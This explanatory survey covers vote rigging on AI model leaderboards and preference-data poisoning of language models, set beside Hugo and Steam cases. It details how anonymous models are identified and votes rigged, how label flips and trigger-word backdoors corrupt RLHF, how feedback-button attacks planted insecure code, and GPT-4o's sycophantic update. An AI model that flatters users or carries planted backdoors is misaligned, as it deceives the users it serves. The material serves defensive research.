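E Pluribus Hugo limits what a group can do with its ballots, but it doesn't stop anyone from buying more of them. The 2024 Worldcon disqualified 377 of the 3,813 votes on its final ballot (Glasgow 2024, 2024). If those votes had counted, the finalist they supported would have won its category. Administrators found no evidence that the finalist knew about the scheme.

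Suspicious votes began to appear in early June among newly bought memberships, according to Glasgow 2024's *2024 Hugo Administrators' Report* (2024). Some of the voters had obviously fake names, including a series that were translations of consecutive numbers. A confidential source reported that at least one sponsor was refunding membership fees to people who confirmed they had voted as instructed. The administrators removed only the votes they considered clearly fraudulent, but believed that many others might have been part of the scheme.

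The final ballot uses instant-runoff voting, which resists misreporting but doesn't protect against added voters. The administrators relied on a separate rule that only real people may vote, and only once each. They noted that the same constitution allows slates, in which different people agree to vote alike.

In review bombing, a crowd posts negative reviews to lower a product's score. Valve, which runs the video game shop Steam, has had a policy against off-topic review bombs since 2019. If its staff decide that a surge of reviews is one, Steam by default leaves every review from that period out of the game's score. Valve doesn't have to judge each reviewer's motives, but the score also loses honest reviews from the same period.

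### How one false vote attracts honest ones

Campaigns on public sites may also change how other people vote. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, tested this on a site where users submit news stories and vote on comments. They randomly gave some new comments an up-vote and others a down-vote, and left the rest alone as a comparison. According to MIT News, the experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months. Because the researchers assigned the votes at random, differences in the comments' quality can't explain the results.

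A false up-vote made the next viewer 32% more likely to up-vote the comment and raised its final score by 25% on average. A false down-vote had no lasting effect on average. Some users followed it, but others responded by up-voting the comment, and Taylor (2013), one of the researchers, explains in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* that these reactions cancelled out. A campaign on a site like this should find it easier to promote an item than to demote one.

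The false votes drew more people into voting, which could have raised scores if the extra voters were unusually positive, but Taylor reports little evidence that they were. Within groups of similar users, the proportion of up-votes changed, so at least part of the effect came from people changing their opinions. The size of the effect varied by topic and by whether the viewer considered the comment's author a friend or an enemy. The researchers changed only one vote per comment, so the experiment doesn't show how much influence a large brigade would have.

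Herding of this kind requires raters to see earlier votes, so it could affect preference data built from forum scores, such as the Reddit comments in the Stanford dataset. It cannot happen directly when a paid annotator sees only a prompt and two answers, or when a chatbot user presses a feedback button without seeing anyone else's ratings. Arena's visitors can't follow earlier votes on the same pair either, and they vote before they learn which models wrote the answers. A model's public reputation could still influence a visitor who recognizes its style.

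### What carries over to model training

The Hugo slates succeeded because honest voters spread their votes across hundreds of works while slate voters concentrated on five. Feedback buttons give a campaign the same advantage because users choose their own prompts, so its members can concentrate on a few. Developers can remove much of this advantage by assigning prompts to raters.

A developer could adapt E Pluribus Hugo by giving each rater a fixed amount of influence on a topic and dividing it among that rater's votes. Someone who voted 500 times about one company would then count no more than someone who voted once. But a campaign could get around the limit with Sybil accounts, which cost less than Hugo memberships because many chatbots offer free accounts. The rule also selects a varied shortlist, whereas a reward model has to give every answer a single score.

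The slates' finalists faced a second vote, in which members could read the works and reject them by voting for No Award. Preference training has no automatic equivalent, but a developer can create a similar check by having people who didn't supply the training data test the model before release. The check will work only if these testers cover the topic the campaign targeted.

Early votes matter less in training than on a forum if later raters can't see them. A Bradley-Terry fit depends on the total number of wins and losses, so a false vote has the same effect whether it comes first or last. Early votes can matter more when a developer trains in several rounds, because the first round's votes shape the model that writes the answers for the next round.

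Publishing totals late also makes a campaign harder to plan. Hugo administrators release their counts after the ceremony, so a group has to guess how many nominations it needs, whereas a public model leaderboard shows the current scores.

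## Vote rigging on public model leaderboards

A public leaderboard hides the models' identities from voters, and Arena excludes any vote cast after the names appear. This protects the ranking only if voters cannot recognize the models, and research on rigging starts by testing whether they can.

### Why the votes matter beyond the ranking

A high rank brings a developer publicity, users and funding. The votes also affect the models, partly as training data. LMArena (2025), now called Arena, promised to publish all the votes behind its public leaderboard from July 2025. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) promises the public only "a fraction" of the data. Collections of about 100,000 and 140,000 votes are already public, and anyone can train a reward model on them.

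Votes also help developers choose which models to release. Arena tells visitors that their votes on unreleased models can "directly influence which models move forward". According to The Decoder, Singh and colleagues' 2025 study, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Meta tested at least 27 model versions there before releasing Llama 4.

Developers may also tune a model to please these voters, as Meta did with Llama 4. Meta's customized entry ranked second, while the unoptimized version did much worse. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* notes that the public release lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the leaderboard version. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the site's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was a customized model "to optimize for human preference".

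Singh and colleagues also found that training a model on more Arena data improved its ranking performance, even when the model did slightly worse on outside tests. The operators rejected the study's conclusions and, The Decoder reports, replied that it is good if testing and data help models match the preferences of millions of people. That defence depends on the votes being honest. If a campaign has supplied some of them, developers will be optimizing partly for the campaign's preferences.

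### Recognizing a model and voting for it

To rig a leaderboard, a campaign first works out which model wrote an anonymous answer, then votes for the model it wants to promote or against the one it wants to demote. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) tested both steps offline in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*.

Asking a model its name often identifies it, but Arena discards votes when an answer reveals the name. The researchers therefore collected answers from 22 models and trained simple classifiers on the words each model tends to use. With well-chosen prompts, the classifiers could tell a target model's answers from other models' with more than 95% accuracy. Using answer length alone gave about 70% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

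Half the answers in these tests came from the target model, but on a site with 130 models, only about one in 130 would. A classifier that mislabels 5% of the target's answers and 5% of everyone else's would raise about seven false alarms for every answer it correctly spots, and the campaign would waste those votes on other models. A company promoting its own model should do better, because it knows far more about what that model writes.

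Huang, Nasr and colleagues then replayed Arena's historical votes and added a simulated attacker who voted only after spotting the target. The table shows some of the results, where a battle is one comparison of two anonymous answers.

| Starting place | Votes the model already had | Place reached | False votes | Battles viewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20,071 | 1 | 696 | 45,000 |
| 3 | 77,509 | 1 | 1,668 | 110,000 |
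| 5 | 47,703 | 4 | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5 | 47,703 | 1 | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129 | 2,443 | 125 | 381 | 24,000 |

Models near the bottom move easily because they have few votes. A model with many votes is hard to move in either direction, and pushing the third-placed model down one place took 3,125 false votes. The attacker viewed about 65 battles for each vote, and any one of the 129 models appears roughly once in that many battles. The vote counts therefore seem to leave out false alarms, and a real attacker might cast several times as many votes.

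The simulation also left out Arena's existing defences, such as bot detection. The researchers reported the weakness to Arena in August 2024 and worked with it on further defences. Arena said in the paper that it knew of no attempts to manipulate the ranking, but this is weak evidence because a successful attempt might go unnoticed.

### Using the votes on other models

An attacker who votes only when the target model appears makes no use of most battles. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* that votes on the other battles can help too. If model B ranks just above model A, A's supporters can lower B's rating by voting for model C over B.

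In one experiment, researchers replayed about 1.7 million historical votes on 129 models and added 20,000 rigged ones. An attacker who voted only in battles that included the target model raised it by about four places on average, while one who used every battle raised it by about ten. Even when the target never appeared in a rigged battle, it rose five or six places. Adding 100,000 honest votes that the attacker couldn't see reduced the gain by only about one place.

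These tests assumed that the attacker knew every model's name. In a more realistic simulation with 25 models and about 23,000 existing votes, the attacker had to identify models with an imperfect classifier. The attacker raised the target model five places on average with the full voting record and three with only the published scores. Publishing fewer votes, as Arena's newer policy allows, would weaken a campaign but not stop it.

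Min and colleagues also tested a filter that discards a vote if the winning model had less than a 30% chance of winning under the existing scores. The filter cut the gain from rigging from about ten places to six or seven. It would also discard honest votes for unlikely winners, which should be fairly common, and so exaggerate the gaps between models.

Recognising the target model's answers more accurately mainly saves the attacker time. Cho and Kim (2026), in *InterPol*, trained a language model to spot a target's answers using increasingly good imitations. On prompts from Arena, it picked the target's answer over another model's in 91% to 100% of cases, depending on the target, compared with 71% to 89% for the word-frequency method. In a simulation on about 140,000 votes, the attacker viewed 19% fewer battles on average than with earlier methods. There was no reduction compared with the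 word-frequency method when the goal was to move the fifth-placed model to first.

Voting against the three leading models as well as for the target made a bigger difference. Raising the fifth-placed model to first then took 22,200 battles instead of 45,800, and across four such goals the number of battles fell by about 70% on average. But the attacker had to cast 3,066 votes instead of 1,618 to get the model to first place, which leaves more false votes for the operator to find. Cho and Kim caution that their figures compare methods and do not estimate what an attack on the live site would require.

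Fleisig and colleagues measured how far false votes could move each of 55 models in a ranking based on a public set of about 100,000 Arena votes. They capped the false votes at 10,000, or about 10% of the total. When the attacker recalculated the ranking before each vote, the largest rise was 20 places. Twenty-three models rose more than ten places, and every model below second place could rise by at least one. A rise of two or three places took fewer than 2,000 false votes. Models just below a group with close scores gained most, because a small increase in score carried them past several rivals.

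Their simpler strategy was to vote for the target when it appeared and for the weaker model otherwise. It raised a model by at most 15 places, but it put 15 models into the top five, compared with eight for the more careful strategy. Both results assume that the attacker can recognize the models. In separate tests, the researchers identified most open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with over 80% precision. Precision for proprietary models was only 40% to 50%, compared with 25% for guessing.

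### Honest votes on chosen prompts

Fleisig and colleagues estimated the effect of strategic prompting, their term for choosing prompts that suit the target model. They found the language in which each model ranked highest and added up to 10,000 copies of existing battles in that language. Reka Core rose from 33rd place to 18th with Hungarian prompts, and Llama 3.1 8B rose from 38th to 23rd with Croatian prompts. As few as 500 added battles were enough to change some models' ranks.

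Part of this effect may be luck. The researchers considered any language with at least 20 battles, and a model can easily do well in 20 battles without being especially good at the language. Copying those battles thousands of times turns a lucky run into a lasting advantage. The researchers also found that models tended to gain more when their best language had fewer battles, which fits this explanation. On a live site, the model might do less well in new battles in that language.

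The method doesn't depend on language, however. When the researchers grouped prompts by whether they involved mathematics, creativity, complexity or specialist knowledge, the largest gain was still 14 places. An operator would find it much harder to notice a rise in creative prompts than in Scots ones. Prompts chosen for the attack can also distort later tests if someone reuses them to evaluate new models.

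### Adding models to change the order

Strategic nomination means adding models to the leaderboard to help a target model. It extends cloning to models that need not resemble the target. If target A usually beats model C and rival B often loses to C, adding copies of C helps A overtake B. Developers, rather than raters, are in a position to do this.

For each target, Fleisig and colleagues added up to ten copies of the model that helped it most. Most gains were between one and seven places, but one model jumped from 19th to fourth. When they combined nomination with strategic prompting, the largest gain was 45 places, though only nine of the 55 models gained more than ten. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies the narrower case in which a developer benefits from submitting copies of its own model.

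The choice of which models to include affects rankings even if nobody intends it to. In the same data, including or excluding one family of models moved others by up to four places. Part of this shift came from the change in the number of battles, but removing the same number at random did not produce all of it.

Arena lists only publicly available models from their original developers, so an outsider could not easily add copies of someone else's model. A company can still test many variants of its own. Singh and colleagues estimated that a developer could gain about 100 points by entering ten near-identical variants and keeping the one that scored highest. Arena's operators objected that real variants differ in quality, so the highest score may not be due to luck. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that since September 2025 the site has marked a model's score as preliminary if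 the model collected votes before release, until enough new votes arrive. New votes should remove most of an advantage gained by luck, but not the effect of a voting campaign that continues after release.

### How many votes a large leaderboard needs

Fleisig and colleagues repeated their tests on datasets from a quarter to twice the original size. The same percentage of false votes produced about the same rise, so the number of false votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the total number of votes. Arena's text leaderboard has more than 5 million votes. At that rate, a rise of two or three places would take up to 100,000 false votes, compared with up to 2,000 on a specialized leaderboard with 100,000 votes.

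The linear rule comes from datasets that the researchers enlarged by resampling existing votes, which keeps the gaps between models the same in percentage terms. The square-root thresholds of voting theory apply only to close contests, so the two results need not conflict. A campaign should need far fewer votes than the linear rule suggests to reverse the ranking of two models that are almost equally good.

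The total number of votes also matters less than the number the target model has received. Arena reports scores on a scale borrowed from chess, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. If a new model has won half of its 1,000 battles against opponents of average strength, fifty false wins would raise its score by about 17 points. The same fifty would add less than a fifth of a point for a model with 100,000 battles and the same record. New models can also be easier for attackers to find. Under its 2025 policy, LMArena gave a new model five times the normal sampling weight until it had 3,000 votes.

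When models are nearly tied, a handful of votes can change even an old ranking. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) estimated how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models, then changed the most influential votes and recalculated the ranking. In a set of 57,477 Arena votes on 64 models, they could change the top-ranked model by reversing three votes, deleting five or adding nine. An earlier study, *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), found that deleting 0.003% of the votes could change the top-ranked model.

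A campaign can't reverse or delete other people's votes or choose which two models the site shows it, so nine votes is close to the fewest it could need. Oyarhoseini and colleagues also simulated an attacker who could act only on pairs as they came up. This attacker needed about 74 votes on average across seven datasets, two of which were basketball and tennis results, to move a model across a chosen line in the ranking, such as into or out of the top ten. The method of Min and colleagues needed 92.

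Random changes hardly affected the order, so careless voting is much less of a threat than a targeted campaign. Under a stricter test, one model overtakes another only if their confidence intervals, the ranges that probably contain their true scores, no longer overlap. Meeting this test took about 13 times as many changes on average, so anyone who treats models with overlapping intervals as tied is much harder to mislead.

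MT-Bench, a smaller collection of votes with expert raters and carefully written prompts, is less fragile. Changing the winner took reversing 46 of its 3,355 votes, and adding up to 5% more votes never changed it. The raters' expertise may explain some of the difference, but so may the number of models. Removing a single model from MT-Bench deletes about 30% of its votes, which suggests that it compares only a handful of models, and near-ties are less likely among so few.

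### Changing how the ranking counts votes

To limit strategic nomination, Fleisig and colleagues adapted the harmonic Borda count, which gives 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. Changes near the bottom of a ranking therefore matter much less than under ordinary Borda. The Pacific island country of Nauru uses the harmonic count in elections, and strategic voting and nomination seem to be much less effective there than in Kiribati, which uses ordinary Borda for some elections.

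Leaderboard data rarely contains a full ranking from each voter. The researchers instead rank the models by their head-to-head results and give each win by the model in place *r* a weight of

$$w = (1-\beta) + \frac{\beta}{r}$$

before fitting the Bradley-Terry model. Here β sets the strength of the reweighting, from 0 (none) to 1 (fully harmonic), and has nothing to do with the penalty β in RLHF. At 0.75, a win by the tenth-placed model counts about a third as much as a win by the leader. The table shows how much nomination could still gain. The last column measures agreement with the ordinary ranking, where 1 means an identical order.

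| β | Average best gain (places) | Largest gain (places) | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.74 | 15 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 2.74 | 14 | 0.993 |
| 0.5 | 2.63 | 10 | 0.974 |
| 0.75 | 2.81 | 8 | 0.946 |
| 1 | 4.39 | 12 | 0.852 |

The researchers prefer a setting of 0.75, which cuts the largest gain from 15 places to eight but slightly raises the average gain. A setting of 0.5 lowers both, but it reduces the largest gain by less. The full harmonic version makes the average gain much higher. Reweighting also discounts honest wins by low-ranked models, and the researchers have not yet studied how well it resists strategic voting or prompting.

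One proposed defense against strategic prompting is stratification, which means sorting prompts into groups and giving each group equal weight. Extra prompts in Hungarian would then make the Hungarian results more precise without increasing their share of the total. But equal weights can give votes in small groups too much influence. With 100,000 votes in 40 language groups, a language with only 20 votes would count as much as 2,500 average votes. Each of its votes would have 125 times the average influence, so a campaign could take over the group with very few votes.

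Operators could avoid this by setting each group's weight to its normal share of use, but they would have to decide what normal use is and which groups to recognize. The researchers also outline a method to reduce the effect of many similar prompts and answers without fixed groups, but they haven't tested it.

### What Arena says it does

In 2025, LMArena listed safeguards that included bot checks, daily vote limits, the removal of very common prompts and a delay before publishing results. That September, it began removing votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns, and in January 2026 it became more consistent in applying its filter for answers that reveal a model's identity. According to its current policy, it reweights votes so that showing some models more often doesn't bias the scores. This reweighting doesn't correct for voters' choice of prompts.

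Arena has also changed where its votes come from. Since March 2026 it has turned 10% of ordinary chat sessions into battles between two random models, and in May it began counting those votes. The extra votes should dilute a campaign's votes if most come from people who visited the site for other reasons. In June Arena launched a separate ranking for AI agents, which uses signals such as whether people download a file or ask the agent to try again. A campaign could fake these signals too, but working through a task with an agent takes more effort than choosing between two answers.

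## How many false labels it takes to change a trained model

On a leaderboard, anyone with the votes can recalculate the ranking to see what a false vote did. In training, a vote affects a network with billions of adjustable numbers, so researchers have to train models on altered data and test them to see the effect. In this attack, called preference poisoning, the attacker inserts or flips preference labels so that the trained model acquires a behaviour the attacker wants. The attack has worked in published experiments with as few as about 100 false labels and as many as about 16,000. Much of that variation comes from what the attacker controls, and some from how the researchers tested the trained model.

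### Flipping labels on a fixed list

In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested how much longer an attacker who controls only the labels could make a model's answers. Longer answers cost more because companies usually charge for language models by the token, a word or piece of a word. The researchers flipped 5% of the labels, or roughly 16,000, in an open dataset of about 330,000 pairs of answers in which annotators had marked the less harmful one.

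Their method, RankPoison, starts with the pairs in which annotators had rejected the longer answer. It keeps only the quarter of the dataset where an honestly trained reward model rates the two answers closest in quality, then flips the labels on the pairs with the greatest difference in length. For comparison, the researchers also flipped the same number of labels at random, again only where annotators had rejected the longer answer. They ran the whole RLHF process on a model with 7 billion parameters.

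| Labels flipped | Average length (tokens) | Answers longer than the honest model's | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63 | – | 7.4% |
| 5%, at random | 74 | 57.1% | 13.7% |
| 5%, by RankPoison | 86 | 73.1% | 9.9% |

The chosen flips added about twice as much length as the random ones and did less damage to safety, so the attack would be harder to notice. Without the quality filter, the attack was stronger but easier to notice, as 82% of answers became longer and 16.7% were harmful. The method also worked for exclamation marks, whose measured frequency in the model's responses rose from 1.7% to 76% after flips that favoured them.

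RankPoison assumes an attacker who can see the whole dataset and change any label, but real annotators see only their own batches. A group that labels a fifth of the data would see about a fifth of the best pairs to flip, so it could make well-chosen flips on about 1% of the dataset. At 1%, RankPoison no longer had a clear advantage over random flips. Access to the developer's reward model matters less, since the attack worked about as well when Wang and colleagues replaced that model with a public classifier of harmful text.

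### Why some flips count for more than others

If a reward model scores answers on length alone, flipping the label on one pair whose answers differ by 200 words changes the fitted scores exactly as much as flipping ten pairs whose answers differ by 20 words. An attacker who flips labels at random wastes effort on pairs that hardly differ in the targeted property.

Training weights each vote by the probability the model gives to the answer the rater rejected. Flipping a vote removes a push towards one answer and adds a push towards the other, so the total change is the sum of the two weights, which is 1 whatever the model currently predicts.

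Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, proved this for DPO on log-linear models, a simplified class that scores each answer by a weighted sum of fixed features. Flipping the label on pair *i* changes the gradient, the slope that training follows downhill, by a fixed amount:

$$\Delta g_i = \beta\,(\psi_{\text{chosen}} - \psi_{\text{rejected}})$$

Here ψ is the list of numbers that describes an answer, "chosen" and "rejected" refer to the labels before the flip, and β is the penalty strength in DPO. Each flip pulls training in a fixed direction by a fixed amount, and these pulls add up. To make training settle on a particular target model, an attacker needs a set of flips whose combined pull cancels the pull of the honest votes at that target.

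How many that takes depends on whether the arrows point the same way. Suppose the honest pull is ten times as long as the longest arrow. If the arrows are parallel, ten flips could be enough. If they are all at right angles to one another, nothing under 100 can work, because their combined length grows only with the square root of their number. In general, Yang and colleagues show that no set of *K* flips can cancel a pull of length *g*, measured in units of the longest arrow, if

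$$g^2 > K + \mu K(K-1)$$

where μ is the closest alignment between any two arrows, from 0 for right angles to 1 for parallel. With a pull of ten and a μ of 0.2, the attacker needs at least 21 flips. This probably favours campaigns with narrow aims. Pairs that concern one company or one habit should differ from each other in similar ways, so flips on them push in similar directions.

Finding the smallest set of flips is NP-hard in general, but a crude method did well in small tests. It picks the flip whose effect lines up best with the change still needed in the model, subtracts that effect and repeats. In one test, the researchers flipped seven of 50 pairs from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset to define a target model, then used the method to identify the flipped pairs. It found all seven in well under a millisecond. This shows that an attacker can find an efficient set of flips when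 one exists, but not how few flips a realistic aim would take, and seven in 50 is already 14% of the data. In a real neural network, the effect of each flip also changes as training proceeds.

*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) describes how an attacker can reduce the number of labels to flip. If a reward model has far more labelled pairs than features, many different sets of labels produce exactly the same scores. An attacker who has one workable set of flips can therefore search for a smaller set with the same effect. When the features are fixed, this search is a convex optimization problem, which standard software solves easily.

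The researchers applied their method to flips that RankPoison had chosen, again 5% of the labels. On Anthropic's dataset of 160,800 pairs, it reduced the number of flips by 20% to 30%, depending on the model, which would cut about 8,000 flips to between 5,600 and 6,400. On a dataset of 73,907 pairs, the reduction was 8% to 13%. On a dataset of 3,820 pairs, there was no reduction, because the models had more features than there were training pairs. Some of the reductions on the largest dataset weakened the attack. In one model, the average increase in answer length fell from 55% to 27%.

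A large dataset therefore gives an attacker more ways to reach a target with few flips, but also more honest votes to overcome. In tests on synthetic data, the attacker began to save flips at about five pairs per feature. Kusaka and colleagues also proved that when a reward model's features stay fixed during training, adding more of them never reduces the amount of flipping needed to reach a given target and can increase it. Their theory assumes the attacker can set the exact probability of each label, but a real rater can only vote one way or the other.

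### Writing the prompts or the answers

Some annotators also write prompts. In Anthropic's dataset, one person typically wrote the prompt and judged both answers. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) studies a malicious annotator in that position, who adds a secret trigger word to harmful requests and marks the more harmful answer as better. If the attack works, the trained model has a backdoor. It complies with any harmful request that includes the trigger word and otherwise behaves safely.

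The researchers simulated this by altering part of an existing set of about 42,500 pairs. Altering 212 pairs, or 0.5%, was enough to corrupt the reward model. With the trigger present, it scored the safer answer higher in 42.5% of test pairs, compared with 73.3% before. But the chat model trained with it stayed safe until the altered share reached about 5%, or 2,100 pairs. A backdoor limited to requests about murder worked at 3%.

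The tenfold gap exists because the attacker doesn't directly control the reinforcement learning stage. The language model writes its own answers there and the reward model scores them, so a corrupted score has an effect only if the language model happens to write something harmful. Experiments that stop at the reward model can therefore greatly underestimate how many false labels an attack needs.

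Choosing the examples carefully brought no consistent benefit, unlike in RankPoison. Altering the most harmful conversations worked worse than altering random ones when 0.5% of the data was changed, but better at 3%. The likely reason is that every altered prompt contained the same trigger, so even randomly chosen flips trained the model toward the same behavior.

In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) let the attacker supply the answers as well as the labels. They had a language model write replies that praised or criticized one of six targets, including Coca-Cola, Pfizer and refugees. They then added 3,500 labeled pairs containing such replies to the Stanford dataset, about 1% of its size, and 2,000 to part of Anthropic's, about 4.6%. They counted an attack as successful if the share of answers mentioning the target in the desired tone kept rising and reached at least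 10% after three rounds of training. The attack succeeded in 18 of 24 cases.

Praise was easier to plant than criticism. In 10 of the 12 cases that aimed at praise, at least 95% of answers contained it, even when the question was unrelated to the target. A developer would notice a model that recommends Coca-Cola in reply to every question, so an attacker trying to stay hidden would need a weaker or more selective effect.

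Ordinary raters cannot do this because they judge answers that the company's model wrote. If neither answer mentions Coca-Cola, no vote can reward praise for it. Datasets built from forum votes, such as the Stanford one, are an exception.

The planted replies were also in the data for supervised fine-tuning, the earlier stage in which a model learns to imitate good answers, so the model was already producing some of the text the attackers wanted before any reward model scored it. When the researchers reranked the model's answers with a reward model trained on clean data, that reward model seldom picked answers with the planted mentions until most of the answers contained them.

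### Voting with feedback buttons

Chatbot users can't write the answers they rate, but Hillel and colleagues found a partial way around this. Their attacker asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and approves the answer only when it is false. Roughly even odds are important because if the model never produced the false statement, the attacker would have nothing to approve, and if it always did, training would have little left to change.

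Models often comply with such requests. GPT-5 produced the false statement in 43% of trials, and the much smaller Qwen 2.5-7B did so in 47%. Zephyr-7B, the model used in the main experiments, included it in 68% of its responses, sometimes with other text around it.

The researchers then trained Zephyr with KTO, which learns from single approvals and disapprovals, on 1,800 feedback examples from an ordinary preference dataset and 200 from the simulated attacker. Afterwards they questioned the model without the instruction to choose at random. In one test the model picked between a true and a false answer, and in another it replied freely.

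| Aim of the attack | False option chosen, multiple choice | False content in free replies |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about an invented animal | 51–65%, up from 5% | No lasting effect |
| False financial news | 81%, up from 34% | No lasting effect |
| Code that skips a security check | 53% | 60% |

For the invented animal, the basic attack reached 51%, about what guessing between two options would give. It therefore removed the model's preference for the truth without making it favour the false claim. When the attacker's prompts also contained the test question, the attack reached 65%, which means it tilted the model towards the false claim.

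Most of the effect vanished in free-form replies, which are closer to what users see. For the animal and the news, the model went back to its original answers in runs with up to 5,000 examples, even when 40% of the examples were poisoned. Few campaigns could supply half of a developer's feedback, but in a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, the model gave the false content in 16% of its replies.

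Insecure code was the exception and the more worrying result. It took only 200 poisoned examples to make 60% of freely written programs skip a check that protects users from eavesdroppers. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it already knows how to do than to override its knowledge with a new claim. Experiments by Baumgärtner and colleagues are consistent with this. Their attack succeeded in every case where, before reinforcement learning, the model already mentioned the target in the desired tone in more than 5.3% of its answers.

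Control over the wording makes a large difference. When the MIT team put examples it had written itself directly into the training data, again 200 of the 2,000, the model chose the falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice trials and repeated it in 93% of free replies.

The training method also seems to matter. With DPO and the same data, the false claim appeared in 11% of multiple-choice answers and 5% of free replies. The researchers call these effects comparable to those under KTO, but 11% is far below KTO's 51%. Their evidence that preference training in general is vulnerable is therefore weaker than their evidence that KTO is.

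Scores on a short test of general knowledge barely changed under either method, so a developer who checked only overall ability would not have noticed the attack. But the main experiments used one 7-billion-parameter model and a small set of false claims, and the team could not test the filters that companies apply to user feedback. The attacker's prompts contain the false claim and an unusual instruction, which a filter could look for.

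### Whether the number or the share matters

Large datasets offer protection if a campaign must falsify a fixed share of the labels, but not if a fixed number is enough. If the required share were 5%, for example, a campaign would need 50,000 false labels in a dataset of a million examples.

Hillel and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. In the financial news test, 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones still led the model to choose the false headline 73% of the time. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern at other stages of training. The researchers trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and mixed in documents where a trigger phrase came just before gibberish. The attack failed with 100 such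 documents, but with 250, every model produced gibberish after the trigger. This held even though the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the poison made up 0.00016% of its training text.

The team also fine-tuned finished models to comply with harmful requests whenever a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

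However, the clean data in these experiments hardly contradicted the poisoned data. Ordinary text is unlikely to contain the trigger phrase, so nothing teaches the model to respond to it normally. In the fine-tuning tests, the extra clean examples were harmless requests, and there were always as many examples teaching the model to refuse harmful requests as there were poisoned examples. Hillel and colleagues explain their own result similarly, saying that feedback on other subjects changes the model in unrelated ways and so doesn't cancel the attacker's influence.

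If 73 raters prefer answer A to answer B and 27 prefer B, a million votes about other answers leave the Bradley-Terry gap between A and B unchanged, but every additional honest vote on that pair weakens a campaign for B. Yang and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Nika and colleagues showing that the number of new preference pairs an attacker must add is proportional to the size of the original dataset. Fleisig and colleagues found a similar proportional rule for leaderboard votes.

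Rando and Tramèr also concluded that the share of poisoned data matters more than the number of poisoned examples. With 3% of the data poisoned, they ran the reinforcement learning stage twice, so that the model saw more poisoned prompts in total than in a single run at 5%. The backdoor was still weaker than at 5%. The comparison isn't clean, because the second run repeated the same prompts and used a reward model trained on fewer poisoned examples. The dataset size also stayed the same throughout, so a larger number of poisoned examples always meant a larger share.

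Research on algorithmic collective action offers a way to reconcile these findings. It studies groups of users who coordinate changes to their own data to influence a company's model, sometimes for reasons many people would support. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) restates the 2023 framework of Hardt and colleagues, in which a company trains a classifier on a mixture of the group's data and everyone else's. The critical mass is the smallest share of the data the group needs to reach a chosen level of success. In one strategy, members plant a signal by adding a distinctive feature to their records, together with the label they want the classifier to attach to it.

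In a simplified calculation, the critical mass depends on how many other people's records carry the signal. Suppose the classifier gives every record with the signal the label most common among such records. If 1% of other people's records also carry the signal, with a different label, the group needs slightly less than 1% of all records, or about 9,900 in a million. If only one in 100,000 of the other records carries it, about ten are enough. Real training needs more than ten, since a pattern has to appear often enough for a network to learn it. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 100 documents were too few, which suggests that this minimum can be in the low hundreds.

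Formal guarantees vary just as widely. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) includes calculations for a single group that plants a signal in datasets of 500,000 to two million records. When the group's target label was "poor", its guaranteed success rose from zero to the maximum as the group's share of the data grew from 6% to 16%. In another test of planting a signal, guaranteed success began to rise at a share of 5% for the label "excellent", 55% for "poor" and 60% for "average". These guarantees are lower bounds, so a real group might succeed with fewer members.

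A campaign's effect depends on how closely its members follow the plan as well as on how many members it has. *Sync or Sink* (2025) examines groups whose members carry out the plan imperfectly, and reports that errors in the labels are especially damaging. It advises organizers to weigh better coordination in a small group against recruiting more people. In a rater campaign, a few dozen people who follow instructions closely might therefore achieve more than a larger group that votes carelessly.

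The number of false labels a campaign needs therefore depends on how many honest votes there are on the same subject. A few hundred might be enough in a dataset of any size if ordinary feedback rarely covers that subject, but the campaign needs more as the number of honest votes grows.

A campaign may also have to continue, since developers who retrain regularly on new feedback might wear down its effects after it stops. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch languages, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. They did not test whether their backdoors survive the safety training that normally follows.

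### Evidence from deployed models

OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. On 28 April the company began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal was one of several changes in the update. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

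The episode is good evidence that button feedback can influence a deployed model, but it doesn't show how much of the change the buttons caused. The update also altered how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI says only that each change may have played a part. The episode also doesn't show how many votes a small group would need, because millions of users probably like agreeable answers.

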